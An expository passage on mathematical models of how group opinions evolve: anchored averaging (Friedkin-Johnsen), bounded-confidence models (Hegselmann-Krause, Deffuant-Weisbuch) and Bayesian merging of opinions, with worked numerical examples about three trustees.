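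A shared logic doesn't guarantee agreement. Friedkin and colleagues note that when everything depends on one central statement, people who accept it accept all the rest and people who reject it reject all the rest, so a population can split into two opposed factions. *Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Belief System Dynamics under Logic Constraints* (2018) studies whether such systems converge, how quickly, and to what. When everyone is fully open and shares the same C, the opinions after t rounds are Wᵗ X(0) (Cᵀ)ᵗ. If conversation multiplies a disagreement by λ each round and logic multiplies it by μ, together they multiply it by λμ. Since |μ| is at most 1, shared logical links can make a disagreement disappear faster but cannot make it last longer.

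### What a single spectrum can hide

After the first round, enthusiasm for spending abroad goes with dislike of online meetings among the trustees. This pattern does not depend on how the two issues bear on each other, though it would be easy to invent an ideology that explains it. The trust matrix puts Ana and Cal at opposite ends and Ben in the middle, and their starting opinions determine which position on one issue goes with which position on the other. If Ana and Cal had swapped their starting opinions on meetings, enthusiasm for spending abroad would have gone with enthusiasm for online meetings, and the fit would have been just as perfect.

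The spectrum also doesn't show that Ben began with a combination of views that matched neither Ana's nor Cal's, and that this combination was gone after one round. He may have had good reasons for it, but it disappeared because of his place in the network, which is also why he now looks like a moderate on both issues.

The logical links between issues may not reflect a real connection. The model only requires people to accept the links, and Friedkin and colleagues show how a few people's arbitrarily linked beliefs can become widespread.

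The two explanations make different predictions. If the issues bear on one another and people recognise it, societies that have had no contact should tend to combine positions in the same way. If the network alone produces the combinations, they should vary with each society's starting opinions. Changing people's minds on one issue and watching their views on the others would also help tell the explanations apart. If an auditor convinced all three trustees after the first round that the right share to spend abroad was 0.45, plain averaging would leave their views on online meetings at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, but a logical link from spending to meetings could shift those views too.

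## What is proved when people stay attached to their first opinion

Under plain averaging, a strongly connected, aperiodic group always ends in agreement, even if it takes thousands of rounds. In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that a person's starting opinion keeps pulling her back, however long the discussion lasts:

x(t+1) = L T x(t) + (I − L) x(0).

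T is the trust matrix, and L is the diagonal matrix of people's openness to influence. Friedkin and colleagues call these W and A in their later extension of this rule to linked issues. Person i has openness lᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. Her new opinion gives weight lᵢ to the average she would adopt under the DeGroot rule and weight 1 − lᵢ to her starting opinion. A person is anchored if her openness is below 1, and fully stubborn if it is 0.

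An anchored person keeps giving weight to her starting opinion, which stays fixed. This is different from putting a lot of weight on one's current opinion. Someone who does that moves slowly, but the opinion she gives weight to changes as she moves, so she can end up anywhere the group does.

### Where the opinions settle

Suppose the three trustees keep the same trust matrix and each have openness 0.5. Plain averaging would take Ana from 0 to 0.2 in the first round, so she now moves half as far, to 0.1.

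| Round | Ana | Ben | Cal | Gap between Ana and Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.425 | 0.819 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.425 | 0.811 | 0.672 |
| Limit | 0.142 | 0.425 | 0.808 | 0.667 |

The limit is a fixed point, a set of opinions x* that the rule leaves unchanged. It satisfies x* = L T x* + (I − L) x(0), which rearranges to

x* = (I − L T)⁻¹ (I − L) x(0).

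For the trustees, this gives three equations. Ana's is a = 0.5 × (0.5a + 0.5b), so a = b/3. Cal's is c = 0.5 × (0.5b + 0.5c) + 0.5, so c = b/3 + 2/3. Ana and Cal therefore end two thirds apart whatever Ben's final opinion is. Solving Ben's equation gives him a final opinion of 0.425.

The formula requires I − L T to have an inverse. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015) show in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* that a group has a single fixed point and always reaches it if and only if everyone is either anchored or hears someone anchored, directly or through a chain of people.

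The anchors permanently affect where people end up, but their opinions at the start of the discussion do not. Suppose the same discussion runs twice, with the same anchors but different starting opinions. After one round, each anchored person's two opinions are closer together than the largest starting gap between any person's two opinions. A round later, the same is true of the people who listen to them, and eventually of everyone, so the two runs converge to the same final opinions. If a speech before the meeting had moved all three trustees to 0.9 without changing their anchors, they would still have ended at 0.142, 0.425 and 0.808.

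People who are neither anchored to their first opinion nor influenced, directly or indirectly, by someone who is follow plain averaging among themselves, and their opinions can still cycle forever. Anchoring prevents such cycles. For example, two people who copy each other can swap opinions forever, but they settle if one of them is even slightly anchored.

### Why disagreement remains

If everyone settled on the same opinion c, an anchored person's equation would be c = lᵢc + (1 − lᵢ)xᵢ(0), which holds only if she started at c. So if two anchored people start with different opinions, the group can't reach consensus. Hegselmann and Krause state more generally that, with enough listening in the group, it reaches consensus if and only if its anchored members start with the same opinion.

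In a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen, opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the model takes them to 60, 60, 75 and 75. According to Parsegov and colleagues, the weights came from experiments with a small group. The third person listens to nobody, so under plain averaging all four would have ended at 75. Anchoring to their first opinions keeps the first two at 60. The fourth ends at 75 only because the pull of her initial 85 happens to balance the pull of the two people at 60.

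How much disagreement survives depends on the network as well as on openness. If everyone has the same openness l, a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ settles at a share

(1 − l) / (1 − lλ)

of its original size. For the pattern that puts Ana and Cal on opposite sides, λ is 0.5 and the share is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. In the society whose two halves give each other 5% of their weight, λ is 0.9. With openness 0.9, 53% of the difference between the halves lasts forever. If the halves give each other only 0.1%, 98% of it does. Under plain averaging, insularity delayed agreement, whereas here it determines how much disagreement is permanent.

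### One stubborn person, or two

Suppose Ana is fully stubborn at 0 while Ben and Cal are fully open. All three then end at 0, even though Cal started at 1, because agreement at 0 satisfies everyone's equation and the group has only one fixed point.

Ana doesn't need to be fully stubborn for this to happen. If her openness were 0.99 and the others' were 1, the group would still end at 0, by the same argument. The trustees would first gather near 0.45, the consensus under plain averaging, and then drift down, halving their distance from 0 about every 280 rounds. Someone who watched only the first 20 rounds would probably think they had compromised. Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, prove more generally that a fully open person whom any anchored person reaches has no influence on where the group ends.

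Now suppose Ana and Cal are fully stubborn, at 0 and 1, and Ben is fully open. Ben settles at 0.5, and his starting opinion again makes no difference. In a larger connected group, every open person would settle somewhere between Ana and Cal, closer to whichever of them influences her more through the network. The open people would then hold a range of stable, moderate-looking views that don't depend on their original opinions.

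When people end with different opinions, influence needs a new definition. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard one, in which a person's influence is the average share of their starting opinion in everyone's final opinions. If everyone's openness is 0.5, Ana, Ben and Cal have influence of about 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29, compared with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under plain averaging. Ben's advantage is smaller because Ana and Cal keep more of their own starting opinions.

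### Discussing the question again

Boards often return to an issue, and members may begin each meeting anchored to the opinions they held at the end of the last one. If each discussion runs until opinions settle, it multiplies the opinions by V = (I − L T)⁻¹(I − L). The rows of V sum to 1 and none of its entries is negative, so a series of discussions is plain averaging with V as the trust matrix. Each discussion reduces the gap between the trustees to two thirds of what it was, so after ten discussions the gap is below 0.02 and their opinions are again approaching 0.45.

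Tian and Wang apply the same mathematics to sequences of related issues, where people's views on one issue shape their initial views on the next. For example, American railways inherited an odd track gauge from English railways, which got it from tramways and ultimately from wagons. Tian and Wang prove that if nobody is fully stubborn and every closed group has at least one anchored member, repeated discussion leads to consensus from every starting point if and only if some anchored person reaches all the other anchored people. Two fully stubborn people with different opinions prevent consensus, since discussion never changes their opinions.

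Repetition also changes what stubbornness does. In a single discussion, an anchored person mainly preserves her own opinion, but over many discussions she brings the others to it. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, give a formula for a person's influence on the eventual consensus. It is proportional to

sᵢ × (1 − lᵢ) / lᵢ,

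where sᵢ is her influence weight under plain averaging. If everyone is equally open, the last factor is the same for all and nothing changes. If Cal's openness is 0.1 and the others' is 0.5, his factor is 9 and theirs is 1, so his influence rises from 25% to 75% and the trustees end at about 0.82.

Influence also depends on how long each discussion runs. If the chair ended each discussion after one round and reset everyone's anchor to their current opinion, influence would be proportional to sᵢ/lᵢ instead. Cal would have 62.5% of it, and the group would end at 0.725.

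Attachment might also fade during a single discussion. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition*, prove that if it fades to zero equally for everyone, the group reaches the same consensus as under plain averaging, but more slowly. If it fades unevenly, the group may end somewhere else.

Votes between discussions can give a holdout still more power. Researchers have applied the repeated model to the climate negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) adds a vote after each round of talks, with the median opinion as the result. Anyone further from the median than a set threshold is fully stubborn in the next discussion, while everyone else is partly anchored. In a strongly connected group, opinions always settle, and consensus is certain if the threshold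 is at least half the initial range of opinions.

In their example, one person starts at 1, four start at 0, and everyone gives all five opinions equal weight. Without votes, they agree on 1/5. With votes, the person who started at 1 is at first too far from the median to compromise, and his refusal moves the other four to about 0.64 in a single discussion. He is then close enough to start compromising, and the group agrees on 5/7.

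Discussing a series of issues can change how much influence each person has, even if opinions don't carry over from one issue to the next. Tian and colleagues study a model in which people weight their own opinion according to how much influence they had on the previous issue. They prove that this process has only one equilibrium distribution of influence, and they give conditions under which the group reaches it. Under those conditions, someone who is overconfident on the first issue gains no lasting advantage from it.

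### Is anchoring a bias?

Parsegov and colleagues call the starting opinions "prejudices" and treat anchoring as the continuing effect of whatever formed them, while Tian and Wang describe it as cognitive inertia. On this reading, the model describes a failure to deliberate well. If Ana's starting opinion of 0 came from a headline she half remembers, it shouldn't still influence her after ten rounds. Its influence would be just as strong if Ben showed her that the headline was wrong, because nothing in the rule can weaken it. Lehrer and Wagner would object that Ana stays at 0.142 even though she gives half her trust to Ben, whose opinion is 0.425.

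*How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) interprets the anchored averaging rule differently, as a game. Each person has an internal opinion that never changes and chooses which opinion to express. Her penalty is the squared distance between the two, plus a weighted sum of the squared distances between her expressed opinion and her neighbours'. If each person minimises her penalty each round, the group follows exactly the anchored averaging rule. The rule's fixed point is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could lower her penalty by changing only her own expressed opinion.

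People in this model behave sensibly, but they compromise less than would be best for the group. If three people in a line have internal opinions of 0, 1/2 and 1, the outer two end up expressing 1/4 and 3/4, while the total cost would be lowest at 1/3 and 2/3. Bindel and colleagues prove that when listening is mutual, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 9/8 of the minimum, which is the ratio in this example. When listening isn't mutual, the ratio has no limit, because a celebrity has no reason to move towards followers she doesn't hear. If this interpretation is right, the trustees in the table moved out of politeness or social pressure, and none of them changed their mind.

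The strongest argument that anchoring is reasonable is that people may have private grounds for their first opinions. Ana may have spent years watching overseas projects fail, while the others hear only her figure. Plain averaging gradually dilutes such information, as it did when Dora and her ten colleagues gave her estimate too much weight. If all eleven had openness 0.5, Dora's influence would fall from about 35% to 25%, and the average of their final opinions would be about as accurate as eight or nine independent estimates, up from six. But each colleague would make little use of the information this preserves. He would lean so heavily on his own estimate that his final opinion would be only about as accurate as two independent estimates.

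Whether stubbornness helps a group therefore depends on who is stubborn. Razaq and Altafini show that repeated discussion is most accurate when each person's influence is inversely proportional to their error variance, provided the errors are independent. Suppose the trustees are estimating a quantity with a true value, Cal's openness is 0.1 while the others' is 0.5, and the others each have an error variance of 1. If Cal's error variance is 1/9, his stubbornness cuts the variance of the eventual consensus from 0.32 to 0.10. If his error variance is also 1, his stubbornness raises the variance of the consensus from 0.375 to 0.60.

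On a factual question, though, private grounds for an estimate justify giving it extra weight, not disagreeing permanently. If Ana could tell the others how reliable her estimate was, and they believed her, all three could weigh the estimates once and adopt the same figure. Continuing to disagree makes more sense if she can't convey her grounds, if the others can't judge them, or if the trustees are not estimating the same thing. Fitting the model to a group's opinions can't distinguish these cases, because someone with a well-founded anchor can have the same openness as someone with an arbitrary one. An experimenter could learn more by discrediting some participants' initial evidence halfway through and seeing whether they still return to their first opinions.

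## Proofs and simulations in which people ignore distant opinions

Anchoring explains lasting disagreement by tying people to their starting opinions. Another explanation is that people stop listening to anyone who disagrees with them too much. In Ulrich Krause's 1997 model, which Hegselmann and Krause later explored in detail, everyone moves in each round to the plain average of all opinions whose distance from their own is at most the confidence bound, ε:

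xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε.

In this Hegselmann–Krause model, who hears whom depends on the current opinions, so the trust matrix can change every round. If the three trustees start at 0, 0.4 and 1 with a bound of 0.5, Ana and Ben agree on 0.2 after one round, and Cal stays at 1 because Ben started 0.6 away. With a bound of 0.6, Ben hears Cal from the start, and all three agree on about 0.456 after two rounds.

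Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues published a similar model in 2000. In each round of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two randomly chosen people meet. If their opinions are within ε of each other, both move to the midpoint, and otherwise neither moves. The two moves cancel out, so the group's mean never changes. In some versions people move only part of the way, and *Opinion dynamics* notes that when the steps are small, their size can affect where the group ends up.

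### Five people on a line

Suppose five people start with opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a bound of 0.15, everyone ignores everyone else, so no opinions change. With a bound of 0.22, the Hegselmann–Krause model gives the following opinions.

| Round | 1st person | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.65 |
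| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.4 | 0.539 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.4 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.4 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The person at 0.4 never moves, but the others can't reach agreement without her. If she is removed, the other four form two pairs after one round, one at 0.1 and one at 0.7, and stay there.

Adding someone can also prevent agreement. If a sixth person joins at 1, no one is left in the middle. The people who started at 0.4 and 0.6 hear each other for three rounds, but the two people on each side pull them apart, and by the fourth round they are 0.27 apart. The group ends in two camps, at about 0.313 and 0.687.

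In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model with a bound of 0.22, the original five can never agree. Only neighbours can compromise at the start, and the first pair to do so leaves a gap of 0.3 beside it, which is wider than the bound. For instance, if the people at 0 and 0.2 meet at 0.1, the next person is at 0.4.

### Why a gap never closes and opinions stop moving

Suppose two adjacent opinions on the line are more than ε apart. Nobody below the gap hears anyone above it, so everyone below averages only opinions at or below the gap's lower edge, and therefore stays at or below that edge. By the same reasoning, everyone above stays at or above the upper edge. This proof works for both models.

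In the Hegselmann–Krause model, people also keep their order on the line. If one person, Low, is below another, High, then anyone whom only Low hears is below everyone High hears, and anyone whom only High hears is above everyone Low hears. Low's average therefore can't exceed High's.

These two facts lead to a proof that the group settles in finite time. Since nobody ever passes the lowest person, his opinion can only rise or stay put, and it can't leave the starting range, so it approaches some limit. He and anyone else whose opinion approaches that limit form the bottom group. The next person up doesn't approach it. If she stayed within ε of the bottom group's highest member forever, she would keep pulling him above the limit by at least some fixed amount, which contradicts his approaching it. So a gap wider than ε eventually opens between them and never closes. From then on, nobody outside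 the bottom group influences its members, and their opinions keep getting closer together. Once they are all within ε of one another, they all compute the same average and agree exactly in the next round. The same argument then applies to the people above the gap.

The last step depends on equal weights. If people gave extra weight to their own opinions, they could approach agreement forever without reaching it. Opinions in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model can also keep changing forever. If three people start at 0, 0 and 1 with a bound of 1, their mean stays at 1/3, so they could only agree at 1/3, but repeated halving never produces exactly that value.

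Lorenz (2007) proved in *Fixed points in models of continuous opinion dynamics under bounded confidence* that both models have the same resting states, in which any two people either agree exactly or are more than ε apart. People with a confidence bound can therefore end in separate camps with complete agreement inside each, whereas anchored people usually end with a spread of different opinions.

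### How long settling takes

*Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* (Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, 2024) collects the proved limits on settling time for the Hegselmann–Krause model. With N people and the same confidence bound for everyone, settling takes at most 3N³ + N rounds. For some constructed starting opinions, it takes at least a constant times N². Nobody has closed the gap between these two results. For five people, the upper limit is 380 rounds, compared with six in the table.

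Typical cases seem to settle much faster than the worst case. Hegselmann and Krause's illustrative simulations with 625 people settled within 15 rounds. But settling time also depends on how people combine the opinions they hear. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026) studies versions in which people move to the median or follow other rules based on rank, and reports that the average settling time can grow exponentially with group size.

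### How many camps, and how far apart

Final camps must be more than ε apart, so opinions between 0 and 1 must end in fewer than 1 + 1/ε camps. Most of what researchers know beyond that comes from simulations that start with opinions spread evenly or drawn at random from the whole range. In single runs from the same random start, Hegselmann and Krause found 38 surviving opinions with ε = 0.01, two camps with ε = 0.15 and consensus with ε = 0.25.

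For large groups with evenly spread opinions, *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (Lorenz, 2008) puts the confidence bound needed for consensus at about 0.27 in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model and 0.19 in the Hegselmann–Krause model. Neither threshold has been proved as a theorem. "Consensus" here means one dominant camp, and in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model a few people may remain at the extremes. Reaching consensus at 0.19 also takes a very large, very evenly spread group and a long time. In one example, a group of 300 people with that bound did not agree.

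The six-person case shows on a small scale how camps form. People at the ends hear others only on one side, so they move inwards and bunch together. The bunches then outnumber the people in the middle and draw them towards opposite sides. This can split a group even if no two neighbours start more than ε apart. Hegselmann and Krause note that up to four people reach consensus exactly when this condition holds, but that this fails for five. Suppose two people start at 0 and one each at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with ε = 0.22. After one round the pair at 0 has pulled the person at 0.2 down to 0.15, while the person at 0.4 has not moved. The gap between them is now 0.25, which is more than ε, so the split is permanent.

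In simulations, camps tend to end up farther apart than the proof requires. Bernardo and colleagues describe a conjecture that the distance is about 2.2ε and that the number of camps is the starting range divided by 2.2ε, rounded up. They report that numerical tests support this formula only as an upper limit on the number of camps. The simulations above are consistent with that limit, since Hegselmann and Krause found 38, 2 and 1 camps where the formula gives 46, 4 and 2.

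We can expect camps to be around 2ε apart. Suppose the bound ε is 0.2 and two equal camps are 0.3 apart. They can stay there forever, but a single newcomer halfway between them would listen to both and influence both, and the camps would slowly move together until they merged. If they were more than 0.4 apart, nobody could be within 0.2 of both.

Raising the bound can break up a consensus. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase turns a consensus into five camps. In Lorenz's computations for the Hegselmann–Krause model, consensus also appears at a bound of about 0.17, below the main threshold.

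Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, offers a proof that Hegselmann's other finding, that only finitely many values of the bound matter, holds for any starting opinions. The last step has a gap, because it assumes that an increasing sequence with an upper limit must be finite, but 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never ends. The limit of 3N³ + N rounds closes the gap. A fixed number of people can go through only finitely many patterns of who hears whom in that time, so only finitely many distances between opinions can matter.

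### When some people are more open than others

Lorenz simulated groups that mix open-minded and closed-minded people. In one Deffuant–Weisbuch example, 1,000 closed-minded people, with a bound of 0.11, ended in four large camps, and 1,000 open-minded people, with a bound of 0.22, ended in two. A group split evenly between the two bounds reached consensus, apart from small groups at the extremes. The closed-minded people maintained a small camp in the centre, where open-minded people would have moved to the larger camps on either side. The open-minded people then slowly pulled the others towards the centre. Lorenz found the same effect across many pairs of bounds and in the Hegselmann–Krause model.

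This consensus can be far from where most people started. In a Hegselmann–Krause simulation with 45 closed-minded people and five open-minded ones, everyone ended near the opposite end of the scale from where the open-minded people began. With the same starting opinions but a different set of five open-minded people, opinions stopped changing with the closed-minded people split into two camps and the open-minded people between them.

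People with a bound of zero never move. Bernardo and colleagues report that adding more of them can sharply reduce the number who end up agreeing with them. For example, suppose one immovable person is at 0, and three people with a bound of 0.24 start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The person who starts at 0.2 stays within range of both the immovable person and the person who starts at 0.4, and eventually all three approach 0. With two immovable people at 0, the person at 0.2 moves to 0.15 in the first round, which puts her out of range of the person at 0.4. She approaches 0 alone, and the other two settle at 0.45.

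When people have different confidence bounds, the proof that opinions settle no longer works, because the order of people's opinions can change and one person may listen to another who doesn't listen back. Bernardo and colleagues described the conjecture that opinions still couldn't oscillate forever as intuitive but unproven. Etesami and Touri (2026), in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*, disproved the conjecture with a six-person example in which opinions repeat every ten rounds.

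In their example, two people with tiny bounds stay at 0 and 1. Next to each is a person with a bound of 0.25, and two more people, each with a bound of 0.59, start at 0.4 and 0.6. The right half always mirrors the left, so following the left is enough.

1. The person near 0 hears only herself and the person at 0, so she halves her distance from 0 each round, starting from about 0.139. Meanwhile the person at 0.4 hears everyone except the person at 1, and stays put.
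2. After four rounds, the people near 0 and 1 have moved so far out that the person at 0.4 can no longer hear the one near 1. He drops to about 0.25.
3. He is now close enough for the person near 0 to hear him, and she starts moving inwards.
4. Her mirror image near 1 moves inwards too, until the person on the left can hear him again. He returns to 0.4 in round ten, and the cycle starts over.

The cycle doesn't require exact starting positions. If she and her mirror image start slightly off by the same amount, each pass shrinks the error by a factor of 1,024.

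### What noise does to lasting camps

In a noisy version of the Hegselmann–Krause model, each person's opinion also gets a small random nudge every round. Bernardo and colleagues describe a theorem for the case where everyone has the same confidence bound ε and the nudges are independent and no larger than ε/2. Under some mild further conditions, all opinions come within ε of one another in finite time with probability 1. They then stay that close, because everyone computes the same average and no nudge moves anyone more than ε/2 from it.

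So camps that would last forever without noise eventually drift into each other's range, but this can take a very long time. If the pairs at 0.1 and 0.7 receive nudges of up to 0.01, they typically need thousands of rounds to merge. Two camps of 1,000 people would need millions, because independent nudges mostly cancel out in a large camp's average.

Larger random changes can have the opposite effect. In simulations where people occasionally jump to a random opinion, they form large camps that roughly persist, with smaller camps appearing between them.

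### Opinions on several issues

When people have opinions on several issues, each person's opinions are a point in a space with one axis per issue, and in each round everyone moves to the average of all the points within ε of their own. If everyone has the same ε and distance is measured in a straight line, a group of N people provably settles within 2N⁴ rounds, however many issues there are. With two or more issues, some starting opinions take at least N²/28 rounds to settle.

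When opinions are points in a plane, groups that have lost contact can regain it, which is impossible on a line. Suppose eight people are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with a ninth at the centre, and each person hears only those within a distance of 0.9. At first, the person at the centre hears nobody. Each of the others hears two neighbours, and averaging with them moves everyone on the circle inwards, to a radius of about 0.805. The person at the centre can then hear all of them, and all nine agree after four rounds.

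### Where the bound comes from

The main weakness of these models is that researchers rarely measure the confidence bound or check that people have a sharp one. They usually try different values, as Hegselmann and Krause did when they varied the bound from 0.01 to 0.4. That is a reasonable way to study a model, but it doesn't show whether a real group will agree, since raising the bound from 0.15 to 0.25 can turn two camps into one. Bernardo and colleagues cite small-group experiments and social media data in which people's opinions moved roughly by averaging, though they add that the weights are hard to find. This evidence supports averaging but gives little support for a sharp bound.

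One response is to make the cut-off gradual, so that influence fades to zero as opinions get farther apart. Bernardo and colleagues report that continuous-time models of this sort behave much like the original, so the sharpness of the cut-off probably matters little.

Whether influence reaches exactly zero matters much more. If people always give some minimum weight to everyone, however distant their opinions, the group reaches consensus, just as it does under repeated averaging. Suppose the pairs at 0.1 and 0.7 give each opinion outside their bound of 0.22 a thousandth of the weight they give to each one inside it. The pairs come within each other's bound after about 500 rounds and agree in the next round.

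Modellers have also changed what people respond to. *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) models people who keep their opinions private and respond to one another's actions, which mix each person's opinion with the group's average action. The paper proves that opinions and actions either reach consensus or form clusters, but only if the pattern of who hears whom eventually stops changing. Hegselmann and Krause later added a pull towards the truth for some people.

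A further problem for values is that whether the group agrees can depend on the scale used to measure opinions. Molignini proves that stretching or shifting all opinions changes nothing if the bound stretches with them, so a survey can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Other changes of scale do matter. Suppose a researcher recorded the five people's approval of some practice on a scale that squares each number, giving 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The order is the same, but with a bound of 0.22 the fifth person is now isolated from the start and the group can never agree. Questions about weight or money usually have units that settle which scale is right. It is much less clear what would make the step from 0.2 to 0.4 in moral approval the same size as the step from 0.6 to 0.8.

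## What is proved about Bayesians who share evidence

In the averaging models, people respond to one another's opinions and never see the evidence behind them. Bayesians who share evidence respond only to what they all observe, and may not even know what the others think. In the river example, Ana and Ben approached agreement because both trusted the test to the same degree. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about when shared evidence makes people's forecasts converge. It does not cover people who only hear one another's conclusions.

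### The merging theorem

Suppose two people watch the same endless series of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. Before it starts, the first person gives each event in the series a probability P, and the second gives it a probability Q. Both then update by Bayes' rule. Their disagreement after n observations is

dₙ = the largest gap, over all events E, between P(E given x₁…xₙ) and Q(E given x₁…xₙ).

E can be an event about the next observation or about the whole infinite future, such as a coin landing heads on more than 60% of tosses in the long run.

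Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability 1. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then dₙ goes to zero with P-probability 1 too. So if two people agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that their forecasts will merge, however much their other probabilities differ.

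The proof follows the ratio

Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ),

which rises when the second person has forecast the latest observation better and falls when the first has. Absolute continuity ensures that, with Q-probability 1, the ratio settles at some finite positive number Z∞. The disagreement depends on how far the first person expects the ratio still to move:

dₙ = E_P(|Z∞ − Zₙ| given x₁…xₙ) / (2Zₙ).

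If the two still gave very different probabilities to some future event, learning whether it happened would change the ratio. So once the ratio has little room left to change, they can't disagree much about anything in the series.

### How quickly a coin brings two people together

Ana and Ben watch tosses of a coin whose chance of heads they don't know. Ana's prior is Beta(1,1), which spreads her probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1. Ben's is Beta(20,5), concentrated around 0.8. Each updates by adding the number of heads to the first figure and the number of tails to the second. Their probability of heads on the next toss is then the first figure divided by the sum of both. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, that probability is 61/102 (about 0.60) for Ana and 80/125 (0.64) for Ben.

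| Evidence | Ana, next toss | Ben, next toss | Gap on next toss | dₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.598 | 0.640 | 0.042 | 0.36 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.13 |

Neither prior rules out any range of values, so the theorem applies. But the values in the last two columns shrink at different speeds. From 100 to 1,000 tosses, the gap on the next toss falls to about an eighth of its size, while dₙ falls only to a bit more than a third. After 100 tosses, Ana and Ben nearly agree about the next toss, but Ana gives a probability of about 0.33 to the long-run share of heads being above 0.62, while Ben gives 0.68.

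More opposed priors take longer to merge. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins for a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior, drawing each coin's chance of heads from the sceptic's prior. The average dₙ was still 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist's prior gave almost no probability to such low chances of heads.

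The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes, and new evidence can widen the gap in the meantime. In another QuantEcon example, one person thinks five outcomes equally likely, while the other gives them probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the initial gap d₀ is 0.2. If they are about to learn only whether the outcome is one of the first two, the first person should expect the gap to rise to 0.3, and the second should expect it to rise to 0.233.

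### When someone rules out the truth

Cal is sure that the coin favours heads, and spreads his prior for its chance of heads evenly between 0.7 and 1. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, his probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.702. It can't fall below 0.7 however many tosses he sees, so he never agrees with Ana and Ben, whose probabilities are near 0.6.

Cal's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ana's, since she gives some probability to every range he does. Hers is not absolutely continuous with respect to his, because she gives probability 0.7 to values he excludes. Cal is therefore certain that their opinions will merge, while Ana gives this a 30% chance. If the long-run share of heads is below 0.7, she will become almost certain of that while he keeps giving it probability zero, so dₙ will approach 1.

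This all-or-nothing outcome holds whenever two people agree on which finite runs of evidence are possible. Each is then certain that dₙ will go either to 0 or to 1. As evidence accumulates, they approach either consensus about the future or the greatest possible disagreement about some part of it.

Absolute continuity can also fail when neither person rules out a range of values. Suppose two forecasters predict a daily measurement that varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. One puts the mean at 0 every day, and the other puts it at 2/√m on day m. Their single-day forecasts converge, but QuantEcon shows that dₙ stays at 1 forever. The shrinking daily differences still add up to unlimited evidence for telling the two forecasts apart. If the second forecaster had said 2/m instead, the differences would have shrunk fast enough for the two to merge.

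*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. A weaker kind of merging, which covers only forecasts of the near future and allows exceptions at a negligible share of times, does not require absolute continuity. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this weaker kind.

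### Agreeing on observations but not on hypotheses

The theorem concerns events in the shared series of observations. People often care more about which hypothesis explains the observations, and they can still disagree about that when they agree on what they will observe.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a probability of 1/2 for H, the hypothesis that a government minister is honest. Each day a newspaper either praises the minister or doesn't. Ana thinks the chance of praise is 0.7 if the minister is honest and 0.3 if he isn't. Ben thinks the paper is corrupt, so he puts the chances at 0.3 and 0.7 instead. On the first day, both put the probability of praise at 0.5. When the days with praise outnumber the days without by six, Ana's odds on H are (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. Her probability for H is about 0.994 and Ben's is about 0.006. Both now put the probability of praise the next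 day at about 0.698.

Ana and Ben give the same probability to every possible run of articles, so dₙ is always zero. No issue of the paper could show that either of them misunderstands it. To find out, they would need evidence from elsewhere, such as court verdicts on former ministers the paper had praised. There may be no such check for questions of value.

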